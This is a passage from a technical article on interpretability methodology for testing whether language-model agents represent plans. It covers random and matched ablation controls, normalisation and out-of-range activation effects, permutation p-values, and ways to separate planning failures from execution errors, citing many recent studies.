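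Shuffling may still leave some of the original direction. *SteerCheck* uses pairs of contrasting examples and randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. If ten pairs all have the same difference d, and seven signs come out positive and three negative, the average is 0.4d. Rescaled to length one, this is the original direction, so ablating it does the same harm. Real differences vary from pair to pair, which makes the overlap smaller, but adding pairs does not necessarily remove it, because what remains of the original direction shrinks at the same rate as the noise from variation between pairs. *SteerCheck* therefore measures how closely the shuffled directions align with the real one.

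Ablating a direction with a known but unrelated meaning is a more demanding comparison than ablating a random one, because it may remove a whole feature, while a random ablation removes a little of each of thousands of features. In a maze, the researcher could ablate the direction for the agent's current row or for the colour of a wall, choosing one with about as much variance as the supposed plan direction. If the agent fails to fetch the key as often after the row ablation as after the plan ablation, the harm is not specific to plans. If it fails as often after the wall-colour ablation, the test is very probably flawed, because the colour has no bearing on the route.

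Such directions also need to be checked for overlap. Nadaf used the same procedure to build one subspace for a speaker's persona and another for writing style. Their overlap was 0.182 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.0016 expected for random subspaces of the same rank. Subspaces with different names can therefore overlap substantially, and removing either may do some of the same harm.

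Researchers can also compare the effects of a single ablation on different outputs. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined how a language model predicts when to break a line of text. One experiment removed a subspace at an early layer that tracked the number of characters in the current line, and compared this with removing a random subspace of equal rank. The targeted removal had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. That pattern is more informative than a fall in average performance because it matches what the subspace supposedly represents. The paper also warns that a subspace found from one feature may carry many others. This was less likely here because the character count was active at nearly all tokens. A plan to fetch a key is relevant in far fewer contexts, so the assumption that its subspace carries few other features would be harder to defend.

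### Equal displacements can do unequal harm

Even a perfect match in displacement does not make two edits equally disruptive. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared edits that move an activation by exactly the same straight-line distance, also called the L2 distance. One edit scales the activation and leaves its direction unchanged. The other rotates it towards a random direction and leaves its length unchanged. For an activation h and a distance δ, the scaling factor and the angle are

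α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖ and θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)),

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If the length is 20 and δ is 5, the first edit multiplies the activation by 0.75 or 1.25, and the second rotates it by about 14°.

The researchers applied these edits at eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model whose activations had lengths of about 15 to 25. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the model's prediction error by 0.368 and scaling raised it by 0.009, a ratio of 42.9 when calculated from the unrounded values. The ratio fell to 5.4 at a distance of 5 and 1.4 at a distance of 20, because the rotated model was already performing about as badly as it could.

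The order reversed on a grammar test, in which the model had to prefer "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs". At a distance of 5, scaling lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%. The order also depended on the model. In TinyLlama, which normalises its activations differently, scaling raised the prediction error about five times as much as rotation did at small distances. The relation between distance and harm is therefore not fixed across tasks and models.

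In Pythia, rotating and scaling each moved the activation by 5 at the first edited layer, but by the last layer the rotated activations were 123.8 away from their original values and the scaled ones 38.9. Two edits matched in size where they are applied may therefore still differ greatly in size at the output.

An ablation rotates an activation and changes its length. In the 4,096-dimension example, removing the chosen component of 30 rotates the activation by about 17° and shortens it from 100 to 95.4. The random subtraction, scaled up to the same size, also rotates it by about 17° but lengthens it to 104. It therefore controls for the size of the displacement and almost entirely for the rotation, but not for the change in length.

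Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, give evidence that such a difference can matter. They treated each activation's length, or norm, separately from its angle to a concept direction, such as one for positive sentiment. They then rotated activations in seven language models to a fixed angle and varied only the length. Rotating activations to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, while keeping their original length, multiplied the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict ordinary text, by 151.8 on average. Making the rotated activations 20% longer reduced that factor to 83.5 and barely changed the intended effect on the output.

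The edit that left the activation longer did less harm, even though it typically moved the activation further from the original. If an activation starts at right angles to the concept, the first edit moves it by 0.76 of its length and the second by 0.85.

The direction of an edit matters even at a fixed angle and length. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated a steered activation a further 0.2 radians, about 11°, without changing its length or its angle to the concept. Rotating towards random directions multiplied perplexity by 1.15 or 1.21, depending on the sign. Rotating towards principal components multiplied it by 1.43 or 1.32. Each figure averages only two experimental settings, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is consistent with the principal-component results in *Beyond Accuracy*. A random control with the same displacement as the ablation is therefore likely to underestimate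 the harm from removing an arbitrary high-variance direction.

One way around these problems is to match the edits by their effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adjusts its control directions until they disturb a model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real steering direction does. It measures the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The match succeeded for 94.7% of the controls. The real directions increased the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the gain stayed near zero for these controls and for others matched on length or fitted to shuffled labels.

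The same method would suit a planning test. The researcher would find random ablations that disturb the agent's predictions on ordinary text as much as the targeted ablation does, then compare the agent's maze performance under each. This would directly test whether ablating the plan directions harms planning more than its general disruption would predict. The result would still depend on the choice of ordinary text, because an ablation might leave predictions on encyclopaedia articles intact but ruin the agent's ability to read a grid.

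### Two worked comparisons

*From Behavior to Mechanism* used a random control in the ablation described earlier, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It split 100 prompts in half, found the direction on one half, tested it on the other, and then swapped the halves. The table shows how many of the 50 test responses derailed. In most of the derailed responses, the model asked for clarification when it could have answered.

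| Test | No ablation | Random direction removed | Chosen direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half tested | 21 | 19 | 9 |
| Second half tested | 23 | 23 | 5 |

The results for individual prompts show the same pattern. In the first test, removing the chosen direction stopped 14 responses from derailing and made 2 others derail. In the second test, it stopped 18 and caused none. Removing the random direction changed the outcome for 4 prompts in the first test and none in the second.

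The random ablation was strong enough to change the wording of 42 of 50 responses in the first test and 44 in the second, but it left the rate of derailing almost the same. This rules out the explanation that applying any projection across all 80 layers, or making any change large enough to alter the wording, stops derailing.

The random ablation does not rule out an effect of size, because it matches the chosen ablation in rank but not in how far it moves the activations. The paper calls the random direction one "of equal norm", but this means only that both directions have length one. Llama's activations have 8,192 numbers and a median length of 12.1 at the layer where the paper found the chosen direction. Removing a random direction would typically move an activation by 12.1/√8,192, or about 0.13, and removing the chosen direction may well have moved it much further.

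Ablating a random direction also can't show what the chosen direction represents. A probe on a much smaller Llama model predicted derailing with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with up to 0.87 for the large model, even though the smaller model had written none of the responses. This is probably because ambiguous prompts lead to requests for clarification, so the chosen direction may partly encode how ambiguous a prompt is. A better control for this would be a direction fitted to ambiguity in prompts that the model went on to answer.

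McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used a more closely matched control. They asked the same Llama model to explain everyday topics while steering it towards something irrelevant. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right", started again and gave a better answer. The researchers then found 26 sparse features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. When they set these features to zero during steering, successful self-correction fell to 2.8% of 4,875 responses.

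The control used three sets of 26 random features, each matched to the chosen features in how often and how strongly they were active. With the same prompts and random seeds, removing these sets gave a self-correction rate of 4.2%, slightly higher than with no ablation but within the margin of error. The fall to 2.8% under the targeted ablation was therefore unlikely to come from switching off just any 26 features with similar activity. The targeted ablation also hardly changed the quality of the model's first attempt, which scored an average of 26.3 out of 100 before and 27.4 after, so it had not made the steered answers worse in general.

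McKenzie and colleagues matched features by their activity in ordinary, unsteered responses, but ran the ablations in steered ones. When the model drifted off topic before correcting itself, the chosen features were 4.4 times as active as in responses without self-correction. If the random features did not become similarly more active, the targeted ablation removed more than the control did at the moments that mattered for the test. An agent's planning features may also be weakly active on most steps and strongly active on a few, such as when the agent reaches a locked door. Researchers should therefore match activity on the steps where they expect the plan to matter, as well as over whole runs.

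The researchers had found the 26 features using the same 38 prompts on which they tested the ablation, so they also tried 20 new prompts. On these, the self-correction rate was 5.0%, and ablation reduced it by 30–45%, which makes the features less likely to be specific to the original prompts. Their function remains unclear. About half were more active in on-topic text and half in off-topic text, and removing either half alone reduced self-correction by a similar amount. If the features simply detected off-topic text, only removing the off-topic half should have had an effect.

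### How many random directions to try

Ablating a single random direction may do unusually large or unusually small damage. Rozanova and colleagues found large variation when they did the reverse of an ablation and kept only a few random directions. With as few as three, a model could perform as well as it did with its full activations, or far worse, depending on which directions were drawn. They warn that a single random baseline can be misleading.

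With several draws, a researcher can compare the targeted ablation with the whole range of random outcomes. Suppose m random ablations are tested and b of them do at least as much harm as the targeted one. The usual p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + m).

The p-value is the probability that the targeted ablation would rank this high if it were another draw from the same random family. The formula adds 1 to count the targeted ablation itself, so p can never be zero. With 20 random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if every random ablation does less harm than the targeted one. That barely meets the conventional 0.05 threshold. If one random ablation does as much harm as the targeted one, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

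| Random draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 199 | 0.005 |

A researcher who tests several layers and reports the best result needs more draws. With ten layers, a simple correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which takes at least 199 draws per layer to reach. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 draws for each control, so it treats the comparison as descriptive, not as a significance test.

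*From Behavior to Mechanism* shuffled labels 200 times to test its probe, which gave p ≈ 0.005, but removed only one random direction in each half of the ablation test. McKenzie and colleagues used three random sets. In both studies, the large number of prompts or responses gives good evidence that the targeted ablation differed from the particular random ablations tried, but much weaker evidence about how other random ablations would have turned out. Testing one random direction on ten thousand tasks measures that direction's effect very precisely, but doesn't show how much the effect varies across random directions. A later section covers how to handle variation between tasks and between runs.

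Some studies use fewer draws and report how many standard deviations the targeted effect lies from the random average. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) does this with eight random directions at each steering strength. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five and reports that its main standardised effect varied only between 4.84 and 5.06 across draws, so the choice of random direction made little difference there. Using fewer draws takes less compute, but a standard deviation estimated from five or eight values is imprecise. It can also mislead if most random ablations do nothing and a few do serious harm, because a small sample may miss the harmful ones.

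Testing an agent with 99 random directions in 100 mazes requires 9,900 complete runs. Each random direction should stay fixed for the whole run and, ideally, across all the mazes, because the targeted ablation removes the same directions throughout. Drawing a new random direction at every step could save runs, but it would lose this match. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* likewise keeps each random direction fixed across its prompts and answer formats.

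The standard way to draw random directions, which SteerCheck uses, is to draw each entry from a normal distribution centred on zero and rescale the vector to length one. This makes every direction equally likely. If the entries were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, they would all be positive, and any two directions in a large space would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A hundred draws would then all test much the same direction.

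Even many properly drawn random directions may be a weak control. In the 4,096-dimension example, a component of 30 is about 19 times the typical random value, so practically none of 999 random directions would have a component that large. If ablating each of the 999 did little harm, the p-value would be 0.001, but it would mainly confirm that the chosen direction was not a typical random one, which its component of 30 had already shown. With the same compute, 99 draws matched on variance or fitted to shuffled labels would be a stricter test of the planning hypothesis.

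## Side effects that can pass for a loss of planning

A targeted ablation can reduce an agent's performance more than any random control does and still leave its planning intact. The ablation may put the activation into a state that never occurs in ordinary runs, change how strongly the rest of the activation affects later layers, or remove information that merely accompanies the plan. A researcher can also produce a false effect by looking at the test results first and then choosing the direction whose removal did the most harm.

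### Activations outside their usual range

An intervention can create combinations of activation values that never occur in ordinary runs, even if each value is ordinary on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for interventions that swap values between activations. Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The researchers also measured departures from ordinary activations in language models for three common methods.

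A departure from the model's ordinary activations is called harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In the pernicious case, an agent might walk into walls because of the unusual activation, regardless of what information the ablation removed.

Setting a component to zero can depart especially far. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all replacement values on one scale. Take two prompts that call for opposite answers. Let a be the component on the tested prompt, a′ the component on its partner, and m the midpoint. Replacing a with v then gives a dose of

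λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 substitutes the other prompt's value. Suppose the component is 10 when an agent is going for the key and 14 when it is heading for the exit. Setting it to 12 gives a dose of 0. Setting the component itself to zero gives a dose of 6 in the first case and −6 in the second. Both doses produce a key signal six times as strong as normal, although the ablation was meant to remove the signal. If the agent then collects keys it doesn't need, the ablation has steered it towards keys rather than erasing its plan.

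Partial doses can reveal this problem. Ahmad and colleagues studied four models as they judged statements true or false, and changed the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Of 81 later directions, 68 changed their contribution to the verdict almost linearly between doses of 1 and −1. Beyond −1, the response usually flattened. A researcher testing an agent could likewise move the component towards the midpoint in small steps. If the scores for the possible moves hardly change until the component leaves its usual range, and then collapse, leaving that range probably caused the collapse. The scores are more useful than the chosen move, which can flip abruptly even when the scores change smoothly.

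Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that an edited activation's distance from ordinary ones is a poor guide to which results to discard. They planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could activate after an intervention, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying these interventions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to leave activations closer to ordinary ones than genuine successes did, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

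Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while holding every later feedforward neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. For an ablated agent, the ranges would come from ordinary runs in which the agent makes the same wrong move. If holding the neurons in range restores the right move, the failure came at least partly from abnormal activity.

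This check matters most for directions trained by intervention. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search went through those pathways. The problem looks rarer in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the direction the model most plausibly uses. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons. But the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range, so these low rates are little evidence of how often interventions depend on unusual combinations of in-range activations.

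### Changes in length and normalisation

Before each block of a transformer reads an activation, a normalisation step divides the activation by its overall size. If an ablation shortens the activation, the divisor shrinks too, and the block reads everything that remains more strongly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the effect for a removal just before the final normalisation. The score of the correct next token changes by

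Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δd,

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, and Δd is the change in what the removed part contributed directly.

In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, removing a component of length 30 shortened the activation from 100 to 95.4, so S/S′ is about 1.048. If the score was 10 and that component contributed 2, the score changes by 0.48 − 2.10 = −1.62 instead of −2, so normalisation offsets almost a fifth of the loss. Removing a random direction shortens the same activation by only about 0.01%, so a random control of equal rank hardly tests for this effect.

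Normalisation can also change an agent's behaviour without any loss of information about the plan. Scaling up the scores of all possible moves by the same factor keeps their order, but an agent that samples its moves will choose the highest-scoring one more often. In earlier layers, normalisation amplifies whatever the ablation leaves behind, which might include the attraction to keys that Arghal and colleagues observed.

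The size of the effect depends on the intervention. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the compensation after a head is ablated. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their experiments to normalisation, but they swapped values between prompts, and a swap need not shorten the activation. They keep a separate control for deletions.

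A researcher can detect the effect by comparing the normalisation divisors in runs with and without the ablation, and can remove it by reusing the intact run's divisors in the ablated run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) froze the divisors in this way in GPT-2 small while looking for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Freezing raised the accuracy score for finding them from 0.941 to 0.983, so normalisation had made the result less clear but had not created it. Rescaling the ablated activation to its original length would not remove the effect, because the next normalisation cancels any scaling of the whole activation. However, freezing the divisors gives the next block an input of unusual size, so agreement between the frozen and ordinary runs is better evidence than either run alone.

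### Very large components that every task uses

In many language models, a few entries of the activation are far larger than the rest at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these entries stay nearly constant across inputs and act as fixed biases. An ablation that disturbs them may harm planning only because it harms the model's performance in general. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that the harm from setting these entries to zero depends on the model, with serious damage in Llama-2-7B, moderate damage in Falcon-7B and apparently none in Falcon-2-11B.

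A planning direction can pick up a massive entry by accident. Suppose the entry is 1,000 at the first token and about zero elsewhere, and a researcher averages activations over all the tokens of each prompt. If the prompts for one plan have 50 tokens and those for the other have 100, the entry averages 20 in the first group and 10 in the second. If that difference of 10 is larger than any difference due to the plan, the "plan" direction points mostly along the massive entry, and removing the direction at the first token destroys most of that entry.

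The warning sign is a component along the chosen direction that is far larger at one or two tokens than anywhere else. The simplest remedy is to leave those tokens out when computing the direction and when ablating it. Their location varies. *House of Cards* (2024) found massive entries at the opening marker in Llama-3-8B, but at the first full stop in Mistral-7B when the text had no opening marker. Mean ablation also preserves the constant if the researcher computes a separate average for each of these positions. An average over all tokens would replace 1,000 with 10 or 20.

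Ordinary high-variance directions pose a milder version of the problem, since many tasks may use them. The controls taken from the top principal components, described in the previous section, help with this milder version. Measuring the agent's prediction error on unrelated text helps with both versions.

### Information that accompanies the plan

A direction fitted to the plan can also encode other differences between the groups, such as prompt length or the words for the moves. Ablating it may therefore remove the agent's ability to write a word like "up". The agent will then fail every maze that starts with that move, even if it has planned the route well.

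Changing the output format can show whether harm comes from the format rather than a loss of planning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* compared answers in their original form with reversed answers to test whether a steering direction followed an answer's label or its meaning. If it followed only one of them, reversing the answers would either leave the effect unchanged or reverse its sign. The average effect, measured relative to random directions, fell from 4.94 to about zero. This is between the two outcomes, so neither label nor meaning alone explains the average. A similar test for an agent could use "A" for up and "B" for down in half the mazes, and swap the letters in the rest. Harm that depends on the letter comes from the output format.

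A model's reports can also be controlled separately from the information it reasons with. In one experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the recipient. Swapping the first changed the reported colour every time and never changed the recipient, while swapping the second changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. A direction may similarly control the move an agent announces without affecting the information the agent uses to work out its route.

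Varying the training material gives another check. Steele and colleagues used some properties, such as wealth and height, to fit a direction that distinguished "in reality" from "in the movie", then tested it on other properties. It classified the context correctly in 83% of cases in Qwen and 89% in Pythia. None of the texts mentioned colour, so it could not be a colour direction. They also varied the order of the clauses, the wording and the amount of filler text. A planning direction fitted in mazes with keys should also work in tasks with other objects and other names for the moves.

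If a suspected companion has its own direction, the researcher can subtract the part of the plan direction that lies along it, as with the overlapping directions earlier. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) used this subtraction on directions averaged over a model's answers. The directions steered the model much less reliably without the component that also appears in activations at the boundary where the answer begins. In a planning test, a similar loss of effect would suggest, but not prove, that the companion caused much of the original effect, because the plan may share part of that direction. With matched prompts, the researcher doesn't have to decide whether the shared part belongs to the plan or the companion.

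### Choosing settings on the test data

If an agent solves 80% of mazes, its scores on random sets of 100 mazes will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a researcher tests ablations at 32 layers and 5 strengths per layer, using new mazes each time, the worst of the 160 results will on average be almost 11 points below 80%, even if no ablation has any effect. A random control tested at only one layer and one strength is much less likely to look harmful by chance.

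The search can also find a real effect that exists only on the test items. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched 11 models for sets of attention heads whose removal made the models' answers resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. A classifier guided each search, which used a single prompt asking for either the story of Cinderella or the steps for making a sandwich. The search succeeded for 54 of 66 combinations of model, prompt and target. On other prompts, removing the same heads still damaged the models' language, but only 1 of 184 answers showed either of the two specific types of aphasia the study targeted.

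The main remedy is to test on fresh data. Another is to search for the best settings for the random controls too. Steele and colleagues tried to make a model answer with the colour from the alternative context by adding a difference-of-means direction at the strength that worked best. This changed the answer in 48% of cases. They then chose the best strength for each of 20 random directions of the same length. These changed the answer in 40% of cases on average, with a range of 16% to 58%, so 48% was not unusual for a random direction.

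*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) fixed its rule for matching controls before opening the confirmation data. It compared each real intervention with 32 random ones, one that used the wrong operation, and four that should have changed nothing. The last four test the software. If replacing an activation with itself alters the output, the code is at fault.

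### When random directions do almost as well

The aphasia study also tried to reverse its lesions. For each type of aphasia, it took the difference between the average activations for patients' transcripts and those for healthy speakers' transcripts, and removed this direction after every layer of the damaged model. It counted a lesion as reversed when the classifier no longer assigned the answer to the targeted type. If the direction had a special role in the impairment, removing it should have reversed lesions much more often than removing a random direction.

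| Intervention | Chosen direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, 54 main lesions | 53 undone | 51, 50 and 50 undone |
| Removal, nine lesions from another search | 9 undone | 21 of 27 attempts succeeded |
| Addition with a negative sign, at equal size | 95% succeeded | 91% succeeded |

The 27 attempts come from testing three random directions on each of nine lesions. Their lower success rate suggests slightly more specificity than the main test does, but it is based on far fewer lesions. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* matched the chosen and random directions in size only for additions. For removals, it did not record how much of the activation each direction took out.

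Counting an answer as "undone" did not mean that it had returned to healthy speech. Of the 53 answers left by the chosen removals, the classifier labelled 52 as scrambled machine output and none as healthy speech. By a separate check for loops and non-words, 35 of the 53 were not fluent, compared with 40 of the 151 left by the random removals. Removing the chosen direction from undamaged models also broke 20 of their 54 answers. The outcome was too easy to achieve because almost any disturbance moves an answer away from a narrow target. In a planning test, it is just as easy to make an agent stop fetching the key, so the test should also count invalid commands and broken text, and specify which wrong moves a loss of planning would produce.

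Steele and colleagues found an equally high baseline in swaps, where they replaced the activation's component along one direction with the component from a different prompt. A typical prompt begins "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green" and ends with another mention of the cup. They measured how often the swap flipped the model's answer to the colour in the painting. In Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over three runs, swapping along a random direction flipped the answer in 56% of cases, along a difference-of-means direction in 59%, and along a trained direction in 96%. In one run, the random and difference-of-means directions both reached 58%.

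An experimenter who assumed a baseline of zero would have attributed an effect to the difference of means, even though a random direction had nearly the same effect. Only the trained direction's additional 40 points need a special explanation. As Liu and Chen's planted pathways show, even these points could come from a route the model doesn't normally use, but the transfer results are evidence against this. The researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied it to others, such as beliefs and past events. It flipped over 80% of answers in Qwen, while random subspaces flipped 28% to 38% across the models tested. A subspace that worked only because of an accident of its training prompts would be unlikely to transfer so well.

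These experiments swapped components rather than deleting them, so the 56% doesn't estimate the effect of a random ablation on an agent. The baseline has to come from the same intervention and measure as the test. It can also vary widely from one random direction to another. When Steele and colleagues added single random directions in one layer, the share of flipped answers ranged from 2% to 57%. In a story-writing experiment, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a random direction changed the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The chosen direction had much larger effects, but the experiment compared it with only one random direction.

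### Sensitivity without a role in planning

Models respond more strongly to changes in some directions than in others, even when the changes are the same size. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, rotating activations towards a difference-of-means direction affects later layers at much smaller angles than rotating them towards a random direction. Researchers used thirty matched prompts per class to compute directions that separated English from Mandarin, Python from Haskell, and male from female. They rotated activations for new prompts at an early layer, kept their length constant, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved.

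Small turns in random directions had little effect, while turns towards the contrastive directions soon produced a strong response. In Qwen, a turn of about 20° towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin. The random directions were differences between activations for random web texts, so they favoured high-variance directions and were a stricter control than uniformly random ones. This difference remained when the researchers let the length change, edited a later layer, or measured the change in the predicted next token. But features from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random directions.

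One explanation is that models suppress small disturbances along most directions as noise, but let through changes along the directions they compute with. The experiments do not establish this, and they pushed activations towards a direction instead of removing one. Still, they show why beating a random control is weak evidence about planning. For example, the direction between English and Mandarin has nothing to do with finding a route through a maze, but disturbing it could easily make an agent fail more mazes than an equally large random disturbance would, for instance by making it write its moves in the wrong language. A researcher who had wrongly labelled it a planning direction would see the result they had predicted.

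A fairer control would use directions to which the model is equally sensitive. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did something similar for attention heads, searching 5,000 sets of three heads for wrong sets that damaged behaviour as much as three heads already known to copy names. Ablating the known heads identified their backups with scores of 0.944 and 0.934 on two sets of prompts. The equally damaging wrong sets scored about 0.40, so damage alone could not explain the result. For an agent, the researcher could combine two controls from the previous section by using directions with a known but unrelated meaning and matching the edits by their effects.

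Ablating a direction may hurt performance more than such controls do even if the direction does not encode the plan. *How Far Can You Steer?* similarly cautions that although its effects were specific to the chosen directions, this does not make those directions the model's unique representation of the behaviour. In a maze task, an ablated direction might encode the positions of the walls. Without that information, the agent will choose bad routes even if its ability to plan is intact.

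## Measuring a loss of planning over many steps

An agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes, is the easiest score to collect in an ablation test. It is a poor measure of planning by itself, because an agent with a perfect plan can still fail by making one mistake while carrying it out. To detect a planning deficit, researchers need to score the agent's choice of plan separately from its execution.

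### Small errors multiply

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent can't correct a mistake. The success rate is then p²⁰, which is about 67% for p = 0.98 and 36% for p = 0.95. An ablation that lowers p from 0.98 to 0.95, perhaps because it makes the agent sometimes misspell a command, nearly halves the success rate without specifically harming planning.

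A random control doesn't solve this problem. If random ablations lower p to 0.97, the success rate is 54%. A difference of two points per step then makes the targeted ablation look 18 points worse over whole tasks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) showed that models can fail long tasks that require no planning. Each model received a list that paired words with numbers. Every turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The named words served as the plan, so the model only had to carry it out. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15, more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

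The errors were not independent either. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the history, models made more errors at turn 100, even though each update was scored only on whether it was correct given the previous total. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not. In agents that act without such reasoning, a few early errors after an ablation can therefore cause more errors later, and the success rate may fall below p²⁰ without any loss of planning. An agent that notices and repairs its errors may do better than p²⁰.

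### Separating planning from acting

One-step tasks can test whether an ablation has damaged the skills that every plan needs. In the maze, the researcher can put the agent beside the key and ask it to pick the key up, or put it at the door with the key in hand. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of questions about planning problems, similarly separates questions about whether one action is possible in a given state from questions about whether a whole sequence of actions reaches the goal.

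Researchers can also use one-step scores to predict success on longer tasks. If the ablated agent gets 95% of single steps right, simple compounding predicts 36% success over 20 steps. If it succeeds only 15% of the time, the 21-point gap needs another explanation. Errors that cause further errors could produce such a gap, so the researcher also needs a control task of the same length. Following Sinha and colleagues, they can give the agent the full route and ask it to carry it out. If the ablated agent follows a 20-step route as well as before but can no longer find one, poor execution can't explain the loss. If it does equally badly at both, poor execution may explain the whole loss.

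Researchers should also sort the agent's errors by type. The agent may write something that is not a command, choose a move the maze doesn't allow, or make a legal move in the wrong direction. Invalid commands are evidence of general damage, and walking into walls may mean the agent has lost track of where the walls are. Legal but wrong moves are the errors a planning deficit should produce, although misreading the map can also produce them.

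Aghzal and colleagues distinguish surface-level failures, such as a malformed command, from trajectory-level failures, in which a well-formed command serves a bad strategy. They studied a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that often tried to use page elements that didn't exist. Many of these elements made sense as part of a strategy, such as a search box on a page that had none. When the researchers amplified the output of one feedforward layer tenfold, the agent still named nonexistent elements, but the names were meaningless strings of characters. Counting nonexistent elements would not distinguish these two failures.

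### Look-ahead and the first action

If an ablation damages planning, it should do more harm on tasks where the agent has to look further ahead. *CubeBench* (2025) shows how to measure this with cube puzzles graded by solution depth. In the benchmark's first tier, GPT-5 stayed accurate at depths 1 to 4, while Grok-4 solved puzzles of depth 1 but got worse at depth 2. An ablation that changed a model's results from GPT-5's pattern to Grok-4's would be more informative than one that lowered its average score. None of these 2025 models solved any puzzle at depth 8, so no ablation could have lowered their scores there.

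A deeper solution may require more look-ahead, but it is also longer, so the agent has more chances to make a mistake. In a maze, the researcher can separate these effects by keeping every correct route at 20 steps and varying how soon a wrong turn leads to a dead end. The agent needs little look-ahead to avoid a dead end 2 steps away and much more to avoid one 10 steps away, but it has the same number of chances to make a mistake on the correct route.

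The first action avoids compounding altogether. A program can find all the shortest routes through a maze, and the researcher can then check whether the agent's first move lies on any of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, made this test harder by adding traps, which are actions that look best at the moment but lead to poor outcomes. Their agents answered questions by following links through a graph of facts. The researchers kept the rest of the agent the same and changed only how it searched:

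| Search method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best-looking link | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Keep several partial paths | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simulate a few steps ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| Simulate ahead and revise earlier estimates | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

When Wang and colleagues forced a correct first action, all the methods they compared performed equally well. When they forced a first action that led into a trap, all the methods failed. The first choice therefore accounted for most of the difference between methods. Researchers could use the same intervention in an ablation test by forcing the correct first move on two agents, one with the targeted ablation and one with a random ablation. If the performance gap between the agents disappears, the harm came from the first choice. If the gap remains,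 the targeted ablation also affects later choices or the agent's ability to carry them out.

The second row shows why one measure is not enough. Keeping several partial paths led to more traps than taking the best-looking link, but errors came later and there were more recoveries. These results come from changing the search procedure around a model, so they support the measures but don't show how an ablation would affect them.

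### Falls near 0% and 100%

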